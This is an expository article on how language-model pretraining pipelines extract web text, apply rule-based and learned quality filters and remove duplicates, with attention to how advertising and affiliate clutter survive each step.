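A language model might recognize that a sales pitch for capsules is off topic in an article about opioid withdrawal, but a program that only measures length and links can't. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes MinerU-HTML, an extractor from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built around a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on AICC, describe the same method under the name Dripper.

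The software first deletes elements that rarely hold main content, such as scripts, headers and asides. This removes a product box if the site has marked it as an aside. The software then cuts the rest of the page into blocks wherever a browser would start a new line, but normally keeps tables and lists whole. It also shortens very long blocks, for example by keeping only the first 200 characters of a paragraph. These steps shrink the average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735.

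The model labels each block "main" or "other". The software sets the rest of the output, so the model can generate only those two words. The software then copies the "main" blocks from a parallel version of the page that still has their full text. The model can wrongly drop or keep a block, but it can't add words that were never on the page.

The small model learns what counts as main content from labels produced by larger models. Ma and colleagues trained it on 870,945 pages whose blocks a large language model had labelled. For their version, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label 986,442 pages, prompting it to act as a "ruthless noise filter". If DeepSeek tended to label fluent product recommendations as part of the article, the small model would probably learn to do the same. The extractor also has to keep or drop each block whole, so it can't remove a sponsored sentence from an ordinary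 paragraph without dropping the entire paragraph.

Running even a small model on every page takes a lot of computing time. Liu and colleagues measured 3.08 pages per second on one A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, a single chip would take about 22 years to process the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 instalment.

Ma and colleagues group pages with the same layout within each subdomain, run the model on one page from each group, and turn its labels into fixed rules for the others. By their estimate, Common Crawl's 300 billion pages fall into about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to process only 0.4% of the pages. A product box usually has the same position on every page built from a template, so one label can remove it from thousands of pages, or leave it on all of them if the label is wrong.

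### Scores on hand-labelled pages

To compare extractors, Ma and colleagues built WebMainBench, a set of 7,887 web pages on which people marked the main content. They drew 90% of the pages at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular sites. One annotator marked each page, a second corrected the marks and a senior inspector settled any differences. Under the annotation instructions, main content includes readers' comments and forum posts but not advertisements, lists of related articles or algorithmic recommendations. An affiliate paragraph that an editor wrote into an article is a borderline case, because the instructions exclude advertisements but favour text written by people.

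The score compares runs of five consecutive words in the extractor's output with those in the marked text. Precision P is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the marked text, and recall R is the share of the marked text's runs that occur in the output. The score combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect match.

MinerU-HTML scored 0.818, compared with 0.636 for Trafilatura and 0.623 for resiliparse. Liu and colleagues later tested more programs on 7,809 pages of the benchmark and on WCEB, a collection of older test sets:

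| Extractor | WebMainBench | WCEB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, labelling the same blocks | 0.902 | not reported |
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Trafilatura, best setting | 0.640 | 0.783 |
| resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| html2text, which converts the page without filtering | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| jusText | 0.478 | 0.693 |

Dripper leads Trafilatura by 24 points on WebMainBench but by only about 3 on WCEB. Dripper's developers also wrote WebMainBench's definition of main content, which may explain part of the difference. WebMainBench also has more varied pages than the older test sets, many of which consist of news and blog articles.

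On WebMainBench, jusText scored lower than html2text, which removes nothing. jusText loses points for dropping tables and short comments, many of which the annotators counted as main content. An extractor can therefore score low without leaving much clutter.

A single advertisement has little effect on an extractor's F1 score. If an extractor returns a complete 900-word article but leaves a 60-word pitch in the middle, its F1 is 0.97. If it removes the pitch but loses the last 100 words of the article, its F1 is 0.94. F1 is a reasonable measure of overall fidelity, but developers who optimise for it have little reason to remove the pitch. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how many of the affiliate or recommendation blocks each program removed.

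### Models trained on differently extracted text

Ma and colleagues also tested whether better extraction produces a better model. They extracted the text of two Common Crawl instalments from 2023, once with MinerU-HTML and once with Trafilatura. They then applied the same duplicate removal, language filter, quality rules and blocklists to both versions, which left 372 billion tokens from MinerU-HTML and 317 billion from Trafilatura. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 62 billion tokens of each version and tested both models on 13 benchmarks.

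The model trained on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.82%, 1.08 percentage points higher than the 49.74% of the model trained on Trafilatura's. The gain was 1.93 points on general knowledge, 0.49 on reasoning and 0.35 on reading comprehension. *Dripper* reports the same averages for what appears to be the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

The MinerU-HTML model was ahead at 14 of 15 checkpoints during training, which makes chance a less likely explanation for its lead. But checkpoints from one run aren't independent, and the researchers report only one run for each version. The model's average fell by 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next and then rose by a full point at the following one, so fluctuations within a run were nearly as large as the final gap.

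Ma and colleagues also highlight that their model beat one trained on FineWeb by 5.69 points in reading comprehension, and they take this as support for keeping a document's structure intact. But the version they built with Trafilatura, the extractor FineWeb also uses, beat FineWeb by 5.34 points on the same tests. Nearly all of the lead must therefore come from something other than the extractor.

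MinerU-HTML's gain over Trafilatura may come more from what it keeps than from what it removes. Its documents were 16% longer on average. When DeepSeek-Chat-V3 compared 10,000 pairs of extracted documents, it chose MinerU-HTML's version in 72% of cases, after weighting for how common each difference in length was. It usually chose the longer version. The researchers also found pages where Trafilatura had kept advertisements that MinerU-HTML removed, but they don't say how common such pages were.

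Li and colleagues, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, compared the three rule-based extractors by running each on the raw pages behind DCLM, then repeating DCLM's filtering and duplicate removal. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor. The filter scores the extracted text, so a page can pass with one extractor's version and fail with another's. Duplicate removal also adds some chance, because it may keep a different one of two similar pages each time. But when the researchers removed duplicates again from the combined set, it shrank by only 7 to 8%.

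The choice of extractor therefore affects which pages enter a training set as well as which blocks remain on them. A page may pass the filter only if the extractor strips out most of its advertising, so better removal of clutter could bring in more pages from heavily commercial sites.

Scores on the general benchmarks hardly differed. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. The general score averages a range of language tasks, the table score is for questions about Wikipedia tables, and the code score is for short programming problems in five languages.

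| Extractor | General score | Table score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

Li and colleagues think the differences in the general score are small enough to be noise. When they trained smaller models three times with each extractor, the scores averaged 28.3 for resiliparse (standard deviation 0.7) and 28.6 for Trafilatura (standard deviation 1.0). In the 7-billion-parameter test, jusText scored five points below resiliparse on MMLU, the set of exam questions, but the researchers warn that MMLU scores are unreliable for models with so little training.

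For the table and code tests, the researchers selected pages with real data tables or blocks of code and mixed them into the training text. On tables, resiliparse's score was more than three times Trafilatura's. On code, those two scored close together and jusText was clearly behind. Adding jusText's version of the code pages gave a lower code score than the 22.5 reached without those pages.

None of these experiments isolates commercial text, and the benchmarks don't measure associations. Changing the extractor affects menus, tables, comments, code and product boxes at the same time, so a gain from less advertising could cancel out a loss from missing tables. The same problem affects an older result that Ma and colleagues cite, in which DCLM's developers gained at least 2.5 points on MMLU by using either Trafilatura or resiliparse instead of the WET files. That result is evidence that removing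 boilerplate in bulk helps, but much of the removed text was probably navigation.

### What strict extraction loses

The features that identify a recommendation block are also common in useful text. Tables have few stop words, lists of references consist largely of links, and comments are often short, so jusText removes much of this text along with the clutter. Sketch Engine's *How to build a linguistically valuable corpus from the web* presents this as a benefit, listing comments, reviews and discussions among the unwanted texts that jusText eliminates. The filtering suits linguists who need complete sentences, but it can deprive a language model of useful text, such as a reader's comment that a product did nothing.

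Looser extraction keeps more clutter. Trafilatura keeps comments by default, and comment sections attract spam. An extractor that keeps tables of clinical results will probably keep price lists too. When Li and colleagues collected pages for their table test, simple rules about rows and columns still let through many product lists and clothing size charts. They trained a classifier to remove these, using tables from web addresses with words like "shop" and "cart" as examples of what to reject. Resiliparse's high table score comes from pages that the researchers had already cleared of many commercial tables, so it doesn't show how useful resiliparse's tables would be in an ordinary crawl.

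A high score for preserving a table's structure doesn't guarantee that a model can learn from the table. Ma and colleagues scored how well each extractor preserved table structure, on a scale where 1 is perfect. MinerU-HTML got 0.74, Trafilatura 0.34 and resiliparse 0.02. Resiliparse scored so low because it drops the table markup and writes out the cells with spaces between them. Yet in Li and colleagues' test, training on resiliparse's text produced the model that was best at working with tables. Trafilatura preserved more of the structure but sometimes lost the tables' contents.

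Developers short of web text have a reason to prefer looser extraction. Li and colleagues show that combining the pages that survive under any of the three extractors yields up to 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, or 58% after further deduplication, with no loss on the general benchmarks. When a page survived under several extractors, one of their two methods always chose resiliparse's version first because it tends to contain the most text. They warn that capturing more of the web may expose models to more harmful or inappropriate content, but they didn't measure how much of the additional text was advertising.

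## What fixed rules and duplicate removal catch and miss

Extraction usually leaves only a page's words, punctuation and line breaks for later steps to use. Developers then apply fixed rules, which compare simple counts with a threshold, and remove text that occurs more than once in the collection. Both methods require little enough computation to run on billions of pages, but neither tests whether a passage is meant to sell something.

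### Rules about lines

Google's developers set out the rules for C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped lines containing the word "Javascript", which usually came from notices asking visitors to enable it. They discarded a whole page if it had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of program code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or any word from a list of obscenities. The obscenity rule can also remove medical and legal pages.

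The punctuation rule works well against recommendation blocks, since most headlines don't end in a full stop. Suppose the extracted text of the invented health page has 20 lines: the title, twelve paragraphs by the nurse, the heading and pitch of the capsule box, "You may also like", and four headlines. C4's rules would keep 13 lines, namely the nurse's paragraphs and the pitch. They would also keep a headline phrased as a question.

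*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes rules for removing leftover interface text from RefinedWeb, a training set for the Falcon models. The rules drop lines that are mainly capitals, only digits, a single word, or a counter such as "3 likes". In lines of up to ten words, they also cut phrases like "items in cart" or a closing "Read more...". If the flagged lines hold more than 5% of a page's words, the rules drop the whole page. This can remove a shop page made up largely of buttons, but a 1,000-word page would need more than 50 words in such lines. The capsule pitch matches none of these patterns.

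FineWeb's own rules keep or drop whole pages. To find these rules, its developers compared a better and a worse version of the same crawl on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. They tested 16 candidate rules by training small models and kept three, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

| FineWeb drops a page if | Tokens removed | Clutter the rule can catch |
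|---|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | keyword lists, bare product lists |
| repeated lines hold at least 10% of its characters | 12.5% | catalogues with the same sales line under every item |
| at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% | price lists, pages of buttons and tags |

Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Hugging Face found that the punctuation rule removed many short lists and pages with only layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up".

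The health page passes all three tests easily. Thirteen of its 20 lines (65%) end in punctuation, only the two short headings have fewer than 30 characters, and no line repeats. FineWeb's rules would therefore keep the whole page, including the headline about detox tea that C4's rules would remove.

### Repetition within a page

DeepMind's rules for Gopher, a 2021 language model, are meant to filter out pages that weren't written for human readers. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives keywords for search-engine optimisation as an example. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight very common words, such as "the" and "with". A bare list of product names or search terms often fails the common-word test.

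The developers also set limits on repetition. They dropped a page if more than 30% of its lines or paragraphs were duplicates, or if the duplicates held more than 20% of its characters. They also dropped a page if its most frequent two-word phrase took up more than 20% of it, with limits of 18% for three-word phrases and 16% for four-word phrases. For sequences of five to ten words, they added up all the repeats, and the limit fell from 15% of the characters for five words to 10% for ten.

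These limits catch only heavy keyword stuffing. In a 200-word page, a four-word phrase such as "best locksmith in Springfield" would have to occur about nine times to exceed the 16% limit, if its words were of average length. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a newer pipeline with the same limits. In that pipeline, limits on the most frequent phrase removed only 0.3% of documents, while limits on longer repeated sequences removed 13%.

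All these limits apply to one page at a time, so they miss the repetition between nine thousand locksmith pages.

### Lists of blocked sites

RefinedWeb also rejects some pages by address, before extracting any text. Its blocklist started from a list of about 4.6 million domains originally meant for universities. Nearly all are adult sites, while only 1,365 are online casinos and 69 are regulated French gambling sites. RefinedWeb separately checks each address for suspicious words. One strong word such as "porn" blocks a page, but milder words such as "escort" block it only in pairs.

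A blocklist can remove a casino's site even if its pages are well written. It doesn't remove a casino advertisement on a health site, and it has no category for affiliate sites or ordinary shops. Gambling spam on a hijacked company subdomain would probably get through too, because the company's domain isn't on the list. Checking for certain words in the address might catch it, but the example words that Penedo and colleagues publish are nearly all sexual, so "slot" or "judi" may not be among the words checked.

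Blocklists also contain mistakes. The university list matched 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages, and a large part of those matches came from fewer than 100 harmless domains, including blogging platforms. The developers found these domains by checking the most frequent matches by hand, then removed them from the list.

### Removing exact repeats

Exact-substring deduplication looks for long passages that occur word for word in more than one place. The software joins all the documents into one text and sorts every starting point alphabetically by the text that follows it. This sorted list, called a suffix array, puts identical passages next to each other, so one pass through it finds them all. A matching passage usually has to be at least 50 tokens long to count.

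Removing repeated passages is the only method here that can take an affiliate block out of a good article and leave the rest. The capsule pitch has 60 words, which is more than 50 tokens, and the site's template repeats it on many pages. RefinedWeb's developers delete every copy of a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens, so the pitch would disappear completely. C4's developers keep one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once, so the four-sentence pitch would remain on a single page. FineWeb's developers don't remove repeated passages, so the pitch could remain on every article that passes their other tests.

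A small change is enough to defeat exact matching. If a site inserts a different product name every 30 words, no stretch of 50 tokens repeats. A 30-word box usually has fewer than 50 tokens, so the method misses it. The method also removes useful repeats, such as a standard credit line that names the source of a text.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

To find pages that are similar but not identical, developers usually treat each page as a set of short word sequences, often five words long. If A and B are the sets for two pages, their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

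J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two templated pages can look almost the same to a reader and still get a low similarity score. Suppose two 200-word locksmith pages differ in every tenth word, starting with the fifth. Each page has 196 five-word sequences. Each of the 20 differing words changes the five sequences that contain it, so 100 sequences differ and 96 are the same. The two pages together have 196 + 196 − 96 = 296 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 96/296, or about 0.32. The usual cut-off is 0.75 or 0.8, so both pages stay in the training set even though 90% of their words match.

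Nobody can compute this score for every pair among billions of pages, so developers estimate it with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the software stores only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and counts two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For two pages with similarity s, the chance of that is

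P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

RefinedWeb uses 450 groups of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off. The table applies both formulas to pairs of 200-word pages whose differing words are at least five words apart. (RefinedWeb compares sequences of tokens instead of words, so its real figures would differ somewhat.)

| Differing words | Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
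| 3 | 0.86 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 85% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 20% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.2% | almost 0 |

MinHash is good at catching spam pages that differ only in a town name that appears a few times, but spammers can mostly escape it by varying 20 words per page. With nine thousand pages, each page has many chances to match another, but the matches concentrate on the few pages whose smallest hash values happen to come from the shared text. If every page had its own words in all 20 places, FineWeb's settings would on average match only about 5% of the pages to any other.

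When MinHash does find a group of near-duplicates, the software keeps one page at random, so one locksmith page always remains. The method can also delete different pages because they share the same clutter. Penedo and colleagues list the eight largest groups in RefinedWeb, each with hundreds of thousands of pages. One group contains different pages from more than 80 domains that share a long block beginning "Customers also liked". If a shared block is much longer than the text around it, the software deletes nearly all the pages in the group, along with any useful text on them.

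### What researchers found in C4

Early training sets contained a lot of repeated text even after some deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found a 61-word passage that occurred 61,036 times in C4, or on about one page in 6,000. The passage includes the phrase "in the field of that make you more inspired", which is missing a name or subject, followed by "We'd be honored if you can apply some or all of these design", which refers to the reader's wedding. It almost certainly came from templated pages of wedding-design ideas, probably picture galleries.

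C4's rule against repeated groups of three sentences probably missed the passage, which contains only one full sentence and the end of another. If the words around the passage changed from page to page, no group of three sentences would repeat.

Other repeated passages advertised wallpaper downloads (40,340 copies), home buying (5,358) and get-well flowers (479). Lee and colleagues used a near-duplicate search to mark 3.04% of C4's pages as duplicates. Most groups of matching pages were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 pages and the largest had 250,933. Exact matching found that 7.18% of the tokens were in a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens.

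Some of the templated pages concerned health. One pair named different hospitals and procedures, an endometrial ablation in Brooklyn and a breast ultrasound in Morristown, but both told readers to compare prices and request a free quote before committing. Besides a MinHash match, the researchers required an edit similarity (a measure of how few changes turn one text into the other) above 0.8. This pair only just counted as duplicates, with a score of almost exactly 0.8, and pages from the same template with slightly more variation would have stayed in the data. The locksmith pair would easily pass the edit similarity check with its score of 0.9, but MinHash would almost never select it for that check.

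Repeated advertising also affected what models wrote. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and had them generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing near-duplicates before training reduced this to 0.19%, and removing exact repeats instead reduced it to 0.14%. They observed that most of the copied passages came from advertisements. This is direct evidence that models can memorise clutter, although these models were small by current standards, and the experiment didn't test whether they mentioned particular products when writing about particular subjects.

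Deduplication helped least with the most frequent text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a follow-up on the same models. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, exact deduplication cut the share a model had memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with sequences that had more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that some copies always escape removal, and a template with tens of thousands of copies is the most likely to have some remain.

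### When removing more duplicates leaves more advertising

FineWeb's developers first tried removing near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl instalments at once. They worked backwards from the newest, so the oldest instalments lost up to 90% of their text because it matched text in later ones. To their surprise, a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on data with the duplicates left in.

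They then looked at one instalment from 2013. The roughly 31 billion tokens that survived global deduplication produced a worse model than the removed text did after it was deduplicated separately. They found more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists in the surviving text. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and turn up in one crawl after another, while much spam appears once and vanishes, so global deduplication removes the old copies of the good pages and leaves the spam.

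The developers switched to removing duplicates within each instalment separately. That left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models. But a sales page that stays online for years can enter FineWeb once per instalment. Hugging Face expects the problem with global deduplication to shrink as other filters improve, since they could remove the spam it leaves behind.

### The good text that rules discard

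Rules based on punctuation and repetition also remove useful pages. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 13 Common Crawl instalments. It applied a standard sequence of C4 and Gopher rules, then a perplexity filter, which drops text that a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and books predicts poorly. Together, these filters cut the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high-quality by 18%, from 127 to 104 billion tokens.

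The same filters removed 24% of the remaining text, according to the researchers' token counts. The filters were therefore only slightly more likely to discard a token that the classifier rated poorly than one it rated highly. The classifier gives higher scores to educational writing, so this comparison doesn't show how well the filters separate advertising from other text.

Su and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. MMLU scores were 54.1 with the filters applied to all the web text, 55.5 without the filters, and 57.5 with the filters applied only to lower-rated text. The average on the other tests stayed between 60.3 and 60.9 and was highest with the filters applied to everything. The main reason to exempt higher-rated text is therefore the extra tokens this keeps, with some support from the MMLU scores.

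Deduplication has improved benchmark accuracy more consistently than fixed rules have. Penedo and colleagues applied their rules and their deduplication separately to four existing datasets. The rules changed average accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.8 percentage points, while deduplication improved it on all four datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

### What current pipelines keep

Researchers disagree most about C4's punctuation rule, which is the best rule for stripping headlines from around an article. *Dolma* (2024) kept it and dropped C4's other rules because it did better alone than the full set in tests. *Dolma* reports that the rule marked 22.7% of all characters for removal. In *RedPajama* (2024), C4's line rules had a negligible effect on benchmark scores. In FineWeb's tests, the punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, but this widely used dataset left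 it out because it removed about 30% of the tokens. FineWeb kept most of C4's other rules and replaced the punctuation rule with its page-level limit of 12%.

Many newer pipelines still use the Gopher and FineWeb rules. Blu-WERP applies both, and *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset that starts from FineWeb and so inherits its rules. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) combines the Gopher rules with MinHash at a cut-off of 0.8 and lists advertisements as one source of near-duplicates.

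Other languages need different thresholds. Idahl and colleagues point out that a rule about final punctuation fails in languages that don't use it, and a rule about word length fails in languages that don't put spaces between words. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) therefore adjust the rules in *FineWeb2* using statistics from each language. They also return to removing duplicates across all instalments, but record how many copies each page had. They then repeat some pages in the training set based on that number and on signs of quality, which improved their models further.

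Nvidia has moved furthest from fixed rules. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports applying the rules and the perplexity filter only to the lower three of Nemotron-CC's five quality levels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using the same recipe on crawls from 2025 and leaving the two lowest levels out of training. The two highest levels, which are exempt from the rules, held 24% of the original Nemotron-CC tokens. Idahl and colleagues found some pure marketing pages even in the top level. No punctuation or repetition rules are applied there, though most of them would probably have passed a fluent sales page anyway.

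Some researchers are still developing simple statistical tests. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure how common each of a page's tokens is across the whole collection, and discard pages whose average or spread is far from the median. On 6 billion tokens, the method took 15 minutes, while a perplexity filter took 216 GPU hours, and it gave a better average score on 20 benchmarks. Like jusText's stop-word test, it can flag a list of search terms even if no phrase repeats, but it is likely to miss a locksmith page written in complete sentences, because such a page has much the same mix of common and rare words as any other.

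## Learned quality filters and line-by-line cleaning

Fixed rules and duplicate removal can leave a lot of marketing in a training set. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) compared German datasets using labels from the propella-1 model. The model labelled 35% of the documents in the German part of FineWeb2 as heavily commercial or pure marketing, and these documents held 143.7 billion of the 381.5 billion tokens. In a crawl of German university websites, it labelled only 1 to 2% of documents this way.

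A learned quality filter is a small classifier trained on examples to score text for quality. To get the examples, developers either collect good and ordinary text or use a large language model to score a sample of pages. They train a small classifier because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. They then discard every page that scores below a chosen threshold.

### FineWeb-Edu's scores for educational value

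*The FineWeb Datasets* describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb for educational pages. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Hugging Face used 410,000 of these scores to train a linear regression on top of an embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers representing its content. It kept pages whose predicted score rounded to at least 3. Used as a classifier at that threshold, the regression had an F1 score of 82% on the other 50,000 pages, measured against Llama's scores.

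The threshold keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Lowering it to 2 would keep 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb*.

The instructions to Llama allow pages to contain advertising. A page earns its first point for some basic educational information, even if it also contains "advertisements and promotional material". The third point still allows "some extraneous information". Only the fourth and fifth points require a page to have little or no irrelevant content. A good article with a product box can therefore reach the threshold even if Llama and the classifier make no mistakes.

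The filter improved scores on exam-style tests. Hugging Face trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The filter also favours pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel, so the gain doesn't show how much removing advertising contributes.

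Hugging Face also checked which words occur together in samples of about 10 billion tokens from each dataset. In FineWeb, names of religions were linked to words such as "singles" and "dating", and the link was strongest for "jewish". Much of this text probably comes from dating sites. The link to dating and intimacy was weaker in FineWeb-Edu, where "woman" was linked to words such as "pregnancy" and "cancer". The difference is evidence that a page filter can change the associations in the data. Hugging Face didn't test whether the models' answers changed too.

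### DCLM's reference texts

DCLM's filter uses fastText, a simple and very fast classifier, trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, taken from OpenHermes 2.5 (a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers) and from popular posts in the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were random web pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the good examples.

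The choice of reference text made a large difference. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports an average score of 41.0 on 22 tasks for a model with 7 billion parameters. The score was 35.7 with Wikipedia as the reference set and 37.5 with a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Keeping 20% of the pages instead of 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

In a comparison using smaller models, filtering with fastText gave a score of 30.2, compared with 27.5 for unfiltered data. Asking a language model whether each page was useful for training gave 28.6. Selecting pages by PageRank, a measure of how many links lead to them, gave 26.1, worse than no filter. The developers couldn't repeat their experiments enough to measure chance variation, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

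This classifier's training data did not label which pages were trying to sell something. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that its examples of good text are mostly instructions and answers to questions, not encyclopaedic prose. A sales page can have the same form, for example by asking which capsule is best for restless nights and then answering in a friendly tone.

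A news article may score lower than such a page. Seo and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples and examined pages with unusual scores. They found unexpected pages among those the classifier rated certain to be good, and concluded that it may have learned to treat news articles and other text without questions and answers as low quality.

Speed is the main reason to accept these errors. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 processors and no GPUs. It estimates that a filter based on a language model needs about 6,000 GPU hours, the same figure Hugging Face reports for FineWeb-Edu.

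### Why one score per page misses clutter

A page filter can only keep or drop the whole page. For the nurse's article about opioid withdrawal, it must either keep the 60-word capsule pitch or throw away 900 words of accurate medical information.

The pitch also has little effect on the page's score. In its simplest form, fastText gives each word a learned vector, averages the vectors and passes the average v̄ through a linear classifier:

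P(good) = σ(w · v̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the article alone would get z = 2, a probability of 0.88, and the pitch alone would get z = −2, a probability of 0.12. The pitch makes up 60 of the 960 words, so the page gets

z = (900/960) · 2 + (60/960) · (−2) = 1.75,

or a probability of 0.85. A threshold would have to fall between 0.85 and 0.88 for the box to make any difference, and then the filter would discard the article as well.

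Pages that contain only sales text don't have this dilution, but fluent ones can still score well, as propella-1's labels for Nemotron-CC's top tier showed.

### What GPT-4o mini found line by line

A filter that judges each line separately can remove a sales pitch and keep the article around it. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) tried this on FineWeb, whose pages had already been through text extraction, rule-based filtering and duplicate removal.

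OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 pages. It received up to 15 consecutive lines at a time so that it could label each line in context. It could mark a line as clean or describe what was wrong with it, creating a new label if necessary, and it produced 547 different labels for bad lines.

The researchers checked samples, and if a label mostly covered good lines, they reclassified it as clean. They also reclassified the 142 labels that GPT-4o mini had used only once. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, sorted the remaining 382 labels into eight groups, with some corrections by hand.

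| Category | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 283,267 | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 13,150 | 4.00% |
| Bibliographical references | 8,768 | 2.67% |
| Promotional and spam content | 7,339 | 2.23% |
| Contact and identification details | 3,898 | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface text | 3,327 | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 3,298 | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative text | 2,992 | 0.91% |
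| Offensive or inappropriate content | 2,433 | 0.74% |

Promotional lines made up about a sixth of the bad lines. There were 37 for every 100 pages, although a few pages full of advertising could account for many of them. The 2.23% is a share of lines, not of words.

Two people checked the labels on 726 lines from 50 pages. Henriksson and colleagues measured each person's agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Across all nine categories, kappa was 0.79 for one person and 0.60 for the other. For the simpler choice between clean and not clean, it was 0.78 and 0.67.

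This is fairly good agreement, but the people saw GPT-4o mini's label before deciding whether to correct it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Also, at a rate of 2.23%, only about 16 of the 726 lines would be promotional, too few to check that category well.

### The small classifier and its cuts

To clean a larger sample of 15 million pages, the researchers trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model suited to classification, on 70% of the labelled lines and tested it on another 20%. Its precision for the clean category was 0.88 and its recall was 0.91. Across all nine categories, it classified 81% of the lines correctly.

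If 86% of the test lines were clean, a program that called every line clean would beat the classifier's 81% accuracy. But that program's average F1 across the nine categories would be only about 0.10, compared with 0.66 for the classifier, so the classifier did learn to tell the categories apart. It mostly erred by calling bad lines clean, which protects good text but leaves some clutter in.

Unlike GPT-4o mini, the classifier labels each line without using the lines around it. It could recognise "Our pick for restless nights" as a sales heading, but a separate line advising people to take one with water before bed might look like ordinary medical advice.

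Some of the highest-scoring lines show the same difficulty. One of the top five expresses delight at how a shirt looked and could come from a product review. Another, "We aim to make the ceremony an enjoyable celebration", could come from a business advertising its services. The lowest-scoring lines are easier cases, such as a list of tags, a patent number and a bank's copyright notice.

The researchers adjusted the classifier's probabilities to correct for the large number of clean lines, then made two versions of the data. Removing lines with less than a 0.50 probability of being clean cut the data by 8%, and raising the threshold to 0.90 cut it by 25%. GPT-4o mini had marked only 14% of lines in the smaller sample as bad. If that rate holds for the larger sample, GPT-4o mini would have called nearly half, or more, of the lines removed at the 0.90 threshold clean.

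### The GPT-2 comparison

Henriksson and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original data and both cleaned versions, with five runs on each version. Every run had 18,994 training steps, enough for one pass through the original data. The models trained on cleaned data therefore saw some of their text more than once.

Models trained on the cleaned versions did better on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes. Both cleaned versions led to a final average score of 0.31, and they matched the original version's best score about 6,000 steps earlier, which is 32% fewer steps. The version with the 25% cut did slightly better than the one with the 8% cut.

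The size of the final gain is unclear. Henriksson and colleagues give it as "0.1 points", but if that were on the same scale as 0.31, the original model would have scored 0.21, which is below the 0.25 expected from random guessing on HellaSwag's four-option questions. The true gain must be much smaller, although the spread between runs suggests that it wasn't just chance.

The experiment is weak evidence about advertising in particular. The filter removed references, metadata, legal notices and broken formatting along with the promotional lines, and removing any of these could explain the gain. References and metadata look nothing like HellaSwag's everyday scenes, so without them the model trains on more text that resembles the test.

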